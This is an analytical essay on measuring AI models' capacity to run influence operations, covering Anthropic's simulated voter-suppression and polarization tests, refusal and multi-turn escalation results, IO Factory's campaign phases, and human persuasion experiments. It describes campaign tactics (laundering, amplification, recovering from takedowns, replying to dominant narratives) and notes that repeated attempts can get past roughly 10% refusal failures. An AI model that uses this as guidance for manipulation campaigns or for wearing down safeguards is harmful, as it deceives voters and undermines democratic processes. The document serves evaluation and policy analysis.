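Anthropic uses two scenarios. In the voter suppression scenario, the model has to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate by astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). In the domestic polarization scenario, it has to find demographic divisions within a country and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group. The second scenario seems to leave more decisions to the model, because it has to choose its own audiences.

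During the campaign, the simulated platforms ban some accounts and limit how often others can post. The model has to detect these restrictions and find a way to keep going, as Spamouflage's operators did after takedowns. Claude plays the simulated users the model is trying to influence. At the end, the evaluators award points against a rubric.

A run therefore tests several stages of a campaign together, from obtaining accounts to assessing results. The main thing missing is time, because a few simulated weeks cannot reproduce the two years the Internet Research Agency spent on its "Bertha Malone" persona.

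### From the first version to the second

In the first version, Mythos Preview completed 59.5% of the voter suppression task and 42.1% of the polarization task, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns* and *Section 8*, two pages of an online summary of the card. The older Opus 4.6 completed 54.4% and 33.7%. Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the polarization task, completing 34.0%, but completed less of the voter suppression task, at 41.8%.

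Anthropic made the test harder in July, arguing that platform defenses and operators' methods had both become more sophisticated. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the changes: a model now has to find a phone number and an email address before it can create an account, it can read the replies to its posts, and in some runs the operator changes the campaign's objective partway through.

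The change of objective is a good addition because real managers also redirect campaigns partway through, as the Internet Research Agency's reviewer of "Secured Borders" did. To handle the change well, a model has to move its personas toward the new aim without making them look like different people.

Anthropic also changed the test's difficulty levels, which now vary the size of the campaign (the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the duration) instead of how much the platforms obstruct the model. This makes the hardest level more like a large state campaign. Anthropic strengthened the simulated defenses overall, but the scores no longer show how quickly a model's performance falls as the defenses improve, which a platform would probably find more useful than a single total.

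Each model now attempts each scenario eight times, up from three, at each of the three sizes, for a total of 48 runs per model. Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32, for the eight runs of each scenario at the largest size.

| Helpful-only model | Card that first gave the score | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 24, 2026 | 18.5 (58%) | 22.0 (69%) |
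| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 24, 2026 | 21.0 (66%) | 24.0 (75%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 24, 2026 | 24.0 (75%) | 23.5 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 23.5 (73%) | 26.0 (81%) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 29.5 (92%) | 28.5 (89%) |

These percentages can't be compared with those from the first version. All three models in the first version did worse on polarization than on voter suppression, but three of the five models in the table did better on polarization. The scenarios did not change, so the new rubric or environment must have made polarization relatively easier. Opus 4.8's 75% on polarization therefore doesn't mean it was more than twice as good as Opus 4.6.

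Mythos 5.1's scores are not the latest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) places its helpful-only variant above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Its card also has a section on influence campaigns, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the topics of a review.

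### How much the scores can show

Small differences in the table may be noise. The median of eight runs is the average of the fourth and fifth highest scores, which is why so many of the figures end in a half. If the runs are independent, the chance that a model's true median lies between its second-lowest and second-highest scores is roughly

1 − 2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ ≈ 0.93

The gap between those two scores gives a rough margin of error. Anthropic reports only the medians, so the margin is unknown. If the middle six runs of Opus 5 ranged from 20 to 27, its half-point deficit to Mythos 5 on voter suppression would be too small to show a real difference. Anthropic sensibly calls those two models comparable. Mythos 5.1's lead of at least five points over Mythos 5 in both scenarios is much more likely to be real.

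A median also doesn't show the best and worst runs, which both matter to operators. Someone who can start ten campaigns and abandon nine cares about a model's best run, while a state agency that would be embarrassed by exposure cares more about the worst. Two models with a median of 24 could present different risks if one always scored 24 and the other ranged from 12 to 32.

The results for the smaller campaigns would also help, because outsiders cannot tell from the largest size alone why a model scored low. If a model scored 30 with a few personas on one platform but 20 at the largest size, its weakness would be keeping track of a large operation, which better memory tools might fix. If it scored 20 at every size, it would more likely lack a basic skill, such as getting accounts or writing believable posts.

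Anthropic calls the result a "campaign execution score", which is a fair name because the test measures how well the model produces and manages a campaign's output. Any reach it measures is among simulated users.

### The two tiers

Anthropic interprets the scores using its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations on AI risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, gives the framework's two tiers for harmful manipulation.

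A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships on its own, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

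The test bears on some of these requirements much better than others.

| Tier 2 requirement | What the simulated campaign can show |
|---|---|
| Runs a campaign from start to finish | A good deal, within the limits of the simulation |
| Targets people systematically | Something, especially in the polarization scenario |
| Needs less than 10% human oversight | Something, since the model works from an initial task and at most a few later instructions |
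| Builds relationships and exploits trust | How the model behaves toward simulated users, but not whether a person would trust it |
| Changes beliefs over the long term, unnoticed | Almost nothing, because there are no human beliefs to change |

The oversight requirement also depends on how evaluators count human involvement, because a manager can redirect an entire campaign with one sentence but may change nothing by approving a hundred routine posts.

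### Whether "inconclusive" was the right verdict

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The test appeared saturated, with the model at or near the highest score the environment could measure. Tier 2 also depends partly on how people respond, which a test with simulated users cannot establish.

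Saturation is the weaker reason, because a near-maximum score still gives a minimum for a model's ability. It does not show whether Mythos 5.1 is slightly or far above the level the test was built to detect.

Anthropic makes the narrower, more defensible argument that the test no longer clearly separates models with abilities near the threshold. If every capable model scores between 28 and 32, a model just below Tier 2 may look the same as one just above it. But this happens because the threshold is close to the top of the scale. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by including harder campaigns, so that a model at the threshold would still score well below the maximum.

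A high score could also mean that the simulation is too easy. If the simulated defenses miss the shared links and timing that exposed real networks, a model could score 29.5 with accounts that Meta would remove within a day. This would be a much better reason to doubt the result than saturation alone. Evaluators could check for this problem by running a published detector on the test accounts and counting how many it flags.

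Anthropic is right that simulated users cannot settle Tier 2. A person who trusts a persona may send it money, repeat its claims to friends or turn up at a rally, while a simulated user only produces text about trusting it. Having Claude play both sides adds another problem. Claude may be unusually receptive to arguments written by another Claude model, or it may recognize their style and respond with more suspicion. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the simulation could overstate or understate a model's influence. Real people are often distracted and don't examine each post as carefully as a language model can, which might make them easier to fool, but they also scroll past most posts without reading them.

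But this objection applied to the test from the start. If Tier 2 requires evidence from people, no score from simulated users could show that a model had reached it. A low score would be good evidence that a model was below Tier 2, because a model that could not keep accounts alive in a simulation would be unlikely to run a campaign on a real platform. Mythos 5.1 scored high, so the test could not show whether it was below Tier 2 or had reached it.

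The same will be true of any model at least as capable, until Anthropic has a better test. Anthropic says it is developing one that will reflect the relevant dynamics more realistically, and strengthening its mitigations in the meantime. Frontier models now come out faster than this kind of work is usually finished. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 about seven weeks after that.

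Anthropic handles similar uncertainty about weapons more cautiously. In the Opus 5 card, it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore treats such models as having the capability and applies the corresponding protections. When the model scored high on Anthropic's own manipulation test, the company reached a verdict of "inconclusive" instead of presuming that the model had reached Tier 2.

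There are good arguments for choosing milder safeguards against influence campaigns than against biological attacks. A biological attack could kill thousands of people, while most exposed influence campaigns reached almost nobody. Strict filters on political writing would also block a lot of legitimate work by campaigners, journalists and researchers. But these arguments are not evidence about whether the model can do what Tier 2 describes, so it would be clearer to treat the capability as likely and argue separately about the response.

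### The verdict on Opus 5, 39 days earlier

In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" and expected it to need substantial human direction for many steps in a real campaign. Opus 5 had earned 73% of the points on voter suppression and 81% on polarization. On September 1, 39 days later, Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.1 that it described as near the ceiling.

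The two verdicts are hard to reconcile on the scores alone. Anthropic does not say where the Tier 2 range begins. If it used the same range in both months and applied it to each scenario separately, the range must begin above Opus 5's scores and no higher than Mythos 5.1's. On polarization, the range would begin between 26.0 and 28.5, so Opus 5 would have been at most 2.5 points short, which is difficult to describe as "well below". On voter suppression, it could have been up to 6 points short, which fits the phrase better.

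Anthropic could reply that the missing points matter more than one would expect from their number, because strength in one area can offset weakness in another on a rubric, but may not in a campaign. A model might write excellent posts and analyze its audience well, but still be unable to continue the campaign because it cannot replace banned accounts.

The oversight requirement gives a rough way to test this reply. If each point stood for one step, and a person had to help with every step the model missed, Opus 5 would have needed help with 19% to 27% of the steps and Mythos 5.1 with 8% to 11%. Opus 5 would then have needed a good deal of human direction, while Mythos 5.1 would have been borderline, since Tier 2's limit is 10%. However, the points may not correspond to steps, and the same assumption would put even Sonnet 5 past the 50% mark for Tier 1 if the steps were all infrastructure.

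The July verdict may also have been based on evidence beyond the scores, such as evaluators' reading of the transcripts. They may have seen mistakes that went unpenalized in the simulation but would matter on a real platform. That would be a reasonable basis for the judgment, but it would mean the rubric was missing something important. Readers would need to know what the mistakes were to tell whether Mythos 5.1 still made them.

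The 39 days between the two publications are not a measure of progress, because Anthropic may have developed the two models at the same time. Mythos is also a different line from Opus, so a fairer comparison for Mythos 5.1 is Mythos 5, which scored 24.0 and 23.5. Mythos 5.1 lost about 70% fewer points on voter suppression and about 60% fewer on polarization. Anthropic used the same method for both, so a change in the rubric does not explain the improvement.

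The dates show how little warning the test gave. Anthropic rebuilt it in July to make it more demanding, and one release later the top scores were too high to be informative. A developer that plans its safeguards around "well below" needs that description to stay true for more than one release. It would help to publish the threshold score in advance and report how far each model falls short of it. Readers would then see a rise from 24 to 29.5 as covering most of the remaining distance, even before anyone had decided what the last few points meant.

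### What refusals add

The fully trained versions of these models refused to take part because both scenarios plainly break Anthropic's rules. This is reassuring about the most direct kind of misuse, but a sensible operator would not ask for voter suppression by name, and the operators Anthropic has caught mostly asked for help with smaller tasks.

Other tests by Anthropic come closer to how such operators behave. One uses 300 single election-related requests that break the company's rules. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them, or all but one. A second test uses 12 scenarios, each run ten times, in which a simulated user escalates gradually over a conversation, for example toward psychographic targeting of voters or packaging invented election claims to go viral. Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations, plus or minus 5 percentage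 points, compared with 91% for Opus 5.

A failure rate of about 10% is high when an operator can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently 10% of the time, seven attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may get an account banned. An inappropriate answer may also give the user very little help. In one conversation, Mythos 5.1 kept refusing to build a list of supporters with invented identities, but in doing so it described how someone could put one together. Evaluators have to decide how much that description helped before they can say how serious the 10% failure rate is.

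Anthropic's *election safeguards update* describes a similar test that follows the step-by-step tactics of an influence campaign. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. Later models have not improved steadily. The Opus 5.5 card reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 on influence campaigns in multi-turn testing, although its helpful-only variant was better at running them. Greater capability with fewer refusals is the worst combination for safety, and a single combined score could have hidden it.

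These tests measure the model without the account monitoring that Anthropic adds in practice. Monitoring might stop an operator whom the model had helped, or might catch them only after several months. Multiplying the refusal rates by the campaign scores therefore does not give an estimate of risk. An estimate would also have to account for the chance that Anthropic notices the account and how much the operator gets done first.

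### Why the EU Code includes manipulation and OpenAI's framework does not

Anthropic's framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is the more likely source of the manipulation tiers. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess in their most advanced models. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

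The Code covers the risk that a model could help someone strategically distort what a large population or a few powerful decision-makers believe or do. It emphasizes extended conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It includes this risk because these abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Both of Anthropic's scenarios target the public, so a model could do badly on them and still be good at influencing powerful decision-makers, for example by gaining the trust of a minister's adviser.

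The Code also requires signatories to define risk tiers that they can measure, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic's Tier 2 fits this poorly because, by the company's own account, its test cannot measure the parts that depend on people. If Mythos 5.1 had reached Tier 2, the higher of the two tiers, Anthropic would also have needed to write a third. Nothing suggests that this affected the verdict, but it is a reason to involve outside evaluators in borderline cases.

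OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework, which can delay a release. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for manipulation in its framework.

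OpenAI's revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A typical influence campaign does far less harm. The harm also tends to build slowly, which gives investigators time to find the accounts and platforms time to remove them.

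Most exposed influence campaigns have reached small audiences, which supports OpenAI's position on severity. Anthropic's experience also supports OpenAI's doubts about measurement. Within five months, Anthropic introduced a test, rebuilt it, and found that it could no longer use the test to answer the question it was built for.

A risk that is hard to measure can still be large, though, and a scale based on deaths and dollars does not account for a stolen election. Some of the harm may also be impossible to undo, because countries rarely rerun a vote after learning that a campaign misled people. Investigations are limited too, because they begin only after the model is available. OpenAI can learn from them how operators have used a model, while a test before release could show that the next model will be able to do much more, so the two approaches work best together.

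OpenAI's own framework no longer tracks persuasion, but the company signed the EU Code in 2025, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation for the advanced models it offers in Europe.

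## IO Factory and other simulated social networks

Anthropic uses its simulated platforms to score the operator of a campaign, while academic researchers have built simulated social networks mainly to study who sees a campaign, who repeats it and how far the audience's opinions move. They can also run the same network again without the campaign, which nobody can do with a real network.

*IO Factory*, which Lukasz Olejnik and colleagues published in August 2026, simulates an influence campaign from initial research to final assessment. It runs on OASIS, an open-source simulator in which language models play the users of a platform like Twitter or Reddit. According to *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), OASIS supports up to one million users, who choose among 23 actions, such as posting and following, while a recommendation system picks the posts they see. OASIS gave its users no way to conspire,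 so *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* added private channels and a group memory. *IO Factory* adds a full chain of command.

### Who takes part in IO Factory

The ordinary users, called civilians, are the audience. Each has a persona, an account and a place in the network of followers, and sees only what the feed, search or other discovery tools show. Campaign agents have accounts that look like those of civilians, but they also receive private guidance from a hidden manager, which has no account. Language models play all three roles. The campaign moves through ten phases.

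| Phase | What the campaign does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the simulated population without posting |
| Narrative design | Drafts possible messages |
| Infrastructure | Sets up its accounts and connections |
| Content production | Publishes its first campaign posts |
| Laundering | Relays the material through other accounts |
| Integration | Joins conversations that civilians can see |
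| Amplification | Spreads the material as widely as it can |
| Absorption | Steps back while civilians come across what is circulating |
| Adaptation | Reviews progress and may return to an earlier phase |
| Evaluation | Stops publishing while the software records the results |

At each step, an agent looks at its own view of the platform and proposes one action. The software carries out the action only if the current phase allows it. A phase usually ends when the campaign meets a condition, such as publishing enough posts, but the software can also force the campaign into the next phase.

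None of IO Factory's phases tests whether a campaign can recover from a takedown, which Spamouflage had to do constantly. The paper leaves platform moderation to future work. The software also shows the manager how far the civilians' beliefs have moved, an advantage no real operator has. A more realistic version would show the manager only what an account owner can see, such as likes and follower counts.

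### From a post to a change in belief

A campaign post has no effect until the platform shows it to a civilian and the software records an exposure. A language model acting as a judge then rates the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and its own confidence in the reading. Finally, a fixed rule converts these ratings into a change in the civilian's belief, which the software stores as a number from 0 to 10:

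Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

- p is the judged persuasiveness of the post.
- τ is the civilian's trust in its source.
- u is a weight for that particular civilian.
- r is a weight that shrinks when the civilian sees the same item again.
- λ is the rate at which this belief can change.
- d is the direction in which the post pushes.
- γ is the judge's confidence.

Suppose a civilian's trust in public institutions is 6.0, and a post attacking those institutions appears in their feed. If p is 0.6, τ is 0.5, u and r are 1, λ is 0.2, d is −1 and γ is 0.9, trust falls by 0.054 to 5.946. If the same post appears again and r drops to 0.5, trust falls by another 0.027.

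This design lets a researcher trace any change in belief to the posts that caused it and see why other posts failed, for example because no civilian saw them or the judge found them irrelevant. But the measured effect also depends on the rule and settings the researchers chose. Since λ multiplies every change, doubling it would roughly double the measured effect of the same campaign.

### Directional lift

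Civilians talk to one another and change their beliefs even when there is no campaign. IO Factory therefore pairs each active run with a baseline run that has the same civilians, platform and rules but no campaign agents or manager. Directional lift is the average movement toward the campaign's target in the active run, minus the movement in the baseline run:

L = q × [(active end − active start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

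Here q is 1 if the campaign wants to raise the belief and −1 if it wants to lower it.

Suppose three civilians begin with trust scores of 5, 6 and 7, an average of 6.0. The average ends at 5.5 with a campaign against public institutions and at 5.9 without it. Trust fell by 0.5 with the campaign and by 0.1 without it, so the lift is 0.4. Without the baseline run, a researcher would have attributed the full drop of 0.5 to the campaign.

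Directional lift compares a campaign with no campaign, so it does not measure a model's uplift. To measure uplift, a researcher would have to include a different campaign in the baseline run, such as one conducted by an older model or simple scripted bots.

### What the runs found

The main results come from two designs, each with 13 pairs of runs, 10,000 civilians and 1,000 campaign agents. In the first design, a single campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In the second, the campaign tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Both designs used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, for every role.

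| Aim | Directional lift | Exposures per civilian | Exposures that changed the belief | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | About 50 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | About 50 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | About 60 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three lifts were statistically significant, so the simulator produces them reliably, but real people might not respond the same way. The lifts are also small, between 1% and 4% of the scale after dozens of exposures per civilian.

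These results don't show that trust in institutions is easier to change than trust in Russia, because the campaign against institutions had one aim instead of two, and far more of the exposures in those runs counted as relevant and strong enough to change the belief. The 42.6% figure also has no baseline, so some of those posts might have appeared without the campaign. The spread of civilians' trust scores rose from about 3.9 in the baseline runs to 4.7 in the active ones, so the campaign seems to have made civilians' trust levels diverge as well as lowering their average trust.

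The campaign had a very large share of the accounts: 1,000 of 11,000, or about 9%. On a real platform, an operator with that share would control millions of accounts. About half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with a campaign agent.

IO Factory also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, but the paper presents it only as proof that the software works at that size. The project's own account, TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, goes further and describes the larger runs as consistent with the smaller ones. It adds that other open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, could also run the system, but the paper notes that the messages may vary between models and calls for systematic comparisons.

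The claim of full autonomy is partly fair. People set the target, the direction and the limits, and the agents chose their own actions, which is more freedom than the Bangladeshi operator's program gave Claude. But the researchers also fixed the sequence of phases and the actions allowed in each. The results are good evidence that a mid-sized open-weight model can fill every role in a campaign when software imposes this structure, but much weaker evidence that the model could organize a campaign without it.

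### How AI agents coordinate

IO Factory's manager tells its agents what to do. Orlando and colleagues studied how much agents coordinate without a manager. They put 10 campaign agents among 40 ordinary ones, half of which shared the campaign's politics, and told the campaign agents to promote a political candidate and a new hashtag. Llama 3.3 70B played all 50. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated it three times under each of three conditions:

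- Shared goal: the campaign agents knew the aim but not who else was working toward it.
- Known teammates: they also knew one another's names.
- Joint planning: every five rounds, they also reviewed their results and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a ranked list of five.

| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
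| Campaign agents' reposts that promoted one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
| Average number of posts in a chain of reposts and replies | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | – |

In the first column, each campaign agent's allies made up only 18% of the other accounts (9 of 49) but received 82% of the agent's reposts. The agents did not need to know who their allies were, probably because accounts promoting the hashtag were easy to recognize. Using separate agents may therefore not keep an operator's accounts from being linked in a similarity network.

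Agents that knew their teammates' names came close to the results of agents that planned together. Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply knowing who their allies are can lead agents to coordinate without explicit guidance. However, in their appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Those instructions may explain some of the increase between the first two conditions, so the shared-goal condition is better evidence that coordination can emerge by itself.

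More coordination brought more reposts, but the diversity of the audience hardly changed, and ordinary agents left about 0.33 comments per campaign post in every condition. More than 80% of the ordinary agents who shared the campaign's politics had adopted the hashtag after seeing it in ten campaign posts. Agents who opposed the campaign's politics took longer to adopt it, and using a hashtag does not necessarily mean agreeing with it.

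Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that 50 agents, one model, one hashtag and three repetitions are a narrow basis for general claims. With only 10 campaign agents, the group soon runs out of new connections to make. The statistical tests also look stronger than they are, because they compare thousands of posts and pairs of agents that influence one another within each run. The same kind of test on whole runs, three against three, could not have given a p-value below 0.1. IO Factory avoids this problem by treating each pair of runs as one observation.

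### Starting, boosting and opposing a narrative

A simulation can also compare styles of campaign. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) built three types of campaign from techniques in the DISARM framework. They used a network of 1,000 agents and varied the campaign's share of the accounts from 0% to 45%, with five runs at each level. Fixed rules and probabilities determined when ordinary agents read, posted or shared, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the campaign's text.

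The first introduced a new narrative about immigration. With a small share of the accounts, its reach was small and unpredictable, and it needed 30% of them to reach more than 80% of ordinary agents. The second found the most common narrative in a discussion of China, Europe and the United States and amplified it. It typically reached over 80% of agents even with few accounts, but changed beliefs only slightly because agreement was already rising without it.

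The third campaign replied to posts that supported the dominant narrative about the war in Ukraine. With 4% of the accounts, it reached more than 90% of agents in four of five runs. Agreement with the narrative grew in the baseline runs but fell at every level of campaign activity.

Replying therefore looks like the most effective approach, but each campaign had a different topic, which may explain the difference. Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge this, though they could easily have run all three campaigns on the same topic in the simulator. An agent also counted as reached after reading a single campaign message, and the simulated platform had no moderation or recommendation system. Many real platforms hide or demote replies from suspicious accounts, which would hurt the third campaign most.

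The study's numerical measure of belief change is flawed too. The researchers asked a language model five questions about each agent's belief, scaled the answers and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare them with earlier answers about the same agent. This measure compares proportions. If all five answers fell from 0.8 to 0.4, each would still be one-fifth of the total, so the measure would record no change. It also doesn't show whether a belief moved toward the campaign's aim or away from it. The study's average belief scores avoid both problems and are better evidence.

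Buitrago López and colleagues call their campaigns "AI-enabled or hybrid" rather than fully autonomous because people chose the goals and the type of campaign. People also chose the goals in IO Factory, so the two projects differ less in autonomy than their descriptions suggest.

### Whether simulated users respond like people

Simulated users can sound like real people without responding as real people would. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that language models can generate realistic discussions among several users, but how convincingly a user writes may not show how easily that user can be persuaded. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in the field, because many studies check only whether the output seems plausible or matches overall statistics.

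Pohl, Mehta and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026). They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each. They then had six models predict each person's final opinion from their starting opinion, demographic details, personality and the same comments.

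Five of the six models showed no clear overall bias toward one side, but their average error per person ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and mostly gave too many neutral answers. When they had to guess a person's starting opinion as well, all six failed to match the human results.

Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in the coordination study, had the largest error of the six models and was the only one with a significant bias. This casts doubt on the study's results for how ordinary agents responded to the hashtag, but much less on its results for how campaign agents treated one another. Buitrago López and colleagues used a model to set each agent's starting belief from its persona, the step at which every model failed.

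Gemma 4 31B had a fairly low error of 0.69 in an additional test of predicting new opinions, but IO Factory uses it to rate how persuasive a post is. Pohl and colleagues found that the six main models' rankings of comments by persuasiveness were almost unrelated to those of the people they were imitating. People also disagreed with one another about the comments, so no single judge could have matched them all. A judge might still predict the average response of a large group, which could be tested by comparing its ratings with human ones, as the IO Factory paper proposes.

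Errors can also build up over time. A model that makes opinions slightly too neutral in one round starts the next round with inaccurate opinions, which Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift". Their study covered only one round of reading, so they did not measure how fast the drift grows. A matched baseline removes drift only if the drift is the same with and without a campaign. Effect sizes have no simple correction either, since *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) cites large-scale replications in which simulations exaggerated the effects seen in people.

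Some evidence supports IO Factory's decision to store beliefs separately from the language model. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared simulated people with real ones in multi-turn conversations. Ordinary prompted models scored 64 for human likeness, while a simulated person with an explicit, continuously updated belief scored 81, close to the human reference score of 80. But that system is a probabilistic model that its developers checked against human responses, whereas IO Factory's rule reflects general findings about persuasion and nobody has yet tested it this way.

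The best evidence in favor of OASIS concerns what users click on. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, added two or four news posts to the 40-post feeds of simulated users. They compared the results with an experiment on real YouTube users, dividing the rise in news engagement by the rise in news shown:

| Experiment | Rise in news shown (percentage points) | Rise in news engagement (percentage points) | Ratio |
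|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Simulation, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

A user who clicked on posts at random would score 1.0, because their share of news clicks would rise as fast as the share of news in the feed. The second simulation's ratio is closer to 1.0 than to the YouTube result, so the ratios are less similar than they look. The comparison is also limited to attention to reliable news and does not cover belief in propaganda.

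Li and colleagues also found that 70% of the simulated users' engagement in the unmodified feeds went to the first three posts. People favor the top of a feed too, but a language model reads the whole feed as one long text and may give more weight to the beginning for different reasons. A simulated campaign that gets its posts to the top could therefore seem far more successful than it would be with real users.

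Small choices in a simulation's setup can affect its results as much as the campaign does. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Rewriting the agents' personas as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, with the same meaning, cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but changed it by only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. In a simulated social network, raising the number of recommended posts from 5 to 10 made agents interact slightly more with others who shared their opinion, while changing how much they remembered had no significant effect.

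An evaluator comparing two models as campaign operators could therefore test both on several simulated audiences, played by different models and with differently worded personas. If the same operator did better with every audience, the ranking would be more credible than any single estimate of belief change. The ranking could still be wrong if all the audiences shared a weakness, such as the tendency toward neutral opinions, so the evaluator would need to check at least some results with people.

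## Experiments on whether AI messages change minds

Tests on simulated users cannot show whether a campaign's messages would change real opinions, so researchers have also tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people. People who agree to read or discuss an AI's arguments often shift their opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. The effect nearly disappears when an AI adds its arguments to conversations about other things. This is a problem for most influence campaigns, which have to reach people who never agreed to listen.

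### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, provides the toughest comparison with human persuaders. It paired 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader for about 19,000 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

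| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

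The debaters had ample opportunity to win. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. It still persuaded people as well as the best humans in the study did. An operator who already employs skilled writers might therefore gain more from a model's low cost than from its persuasiveness.

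*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, also found that evidence mattered most. An AI that argued without facts or reasoned counterarguments was much less persuasive than the other versions. Keeping the AI's replies short roughly halved the length of the conversations but left it about as persuasive as the standard version. The shorter conversations still contained almost 18 claims on average, which may be why the cut made so little difference.

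In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Evidence about behavior is useful because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, had found that attitudes and behavior do not always change together. Still, giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

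Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. Surveying people only at the end of a conversation would have overstated the AI's lasting effect on attitudes almost sevenfold.

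Voters may be harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an American experiment with more than 2,000 participants, published in *Nature*. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That shift was still roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

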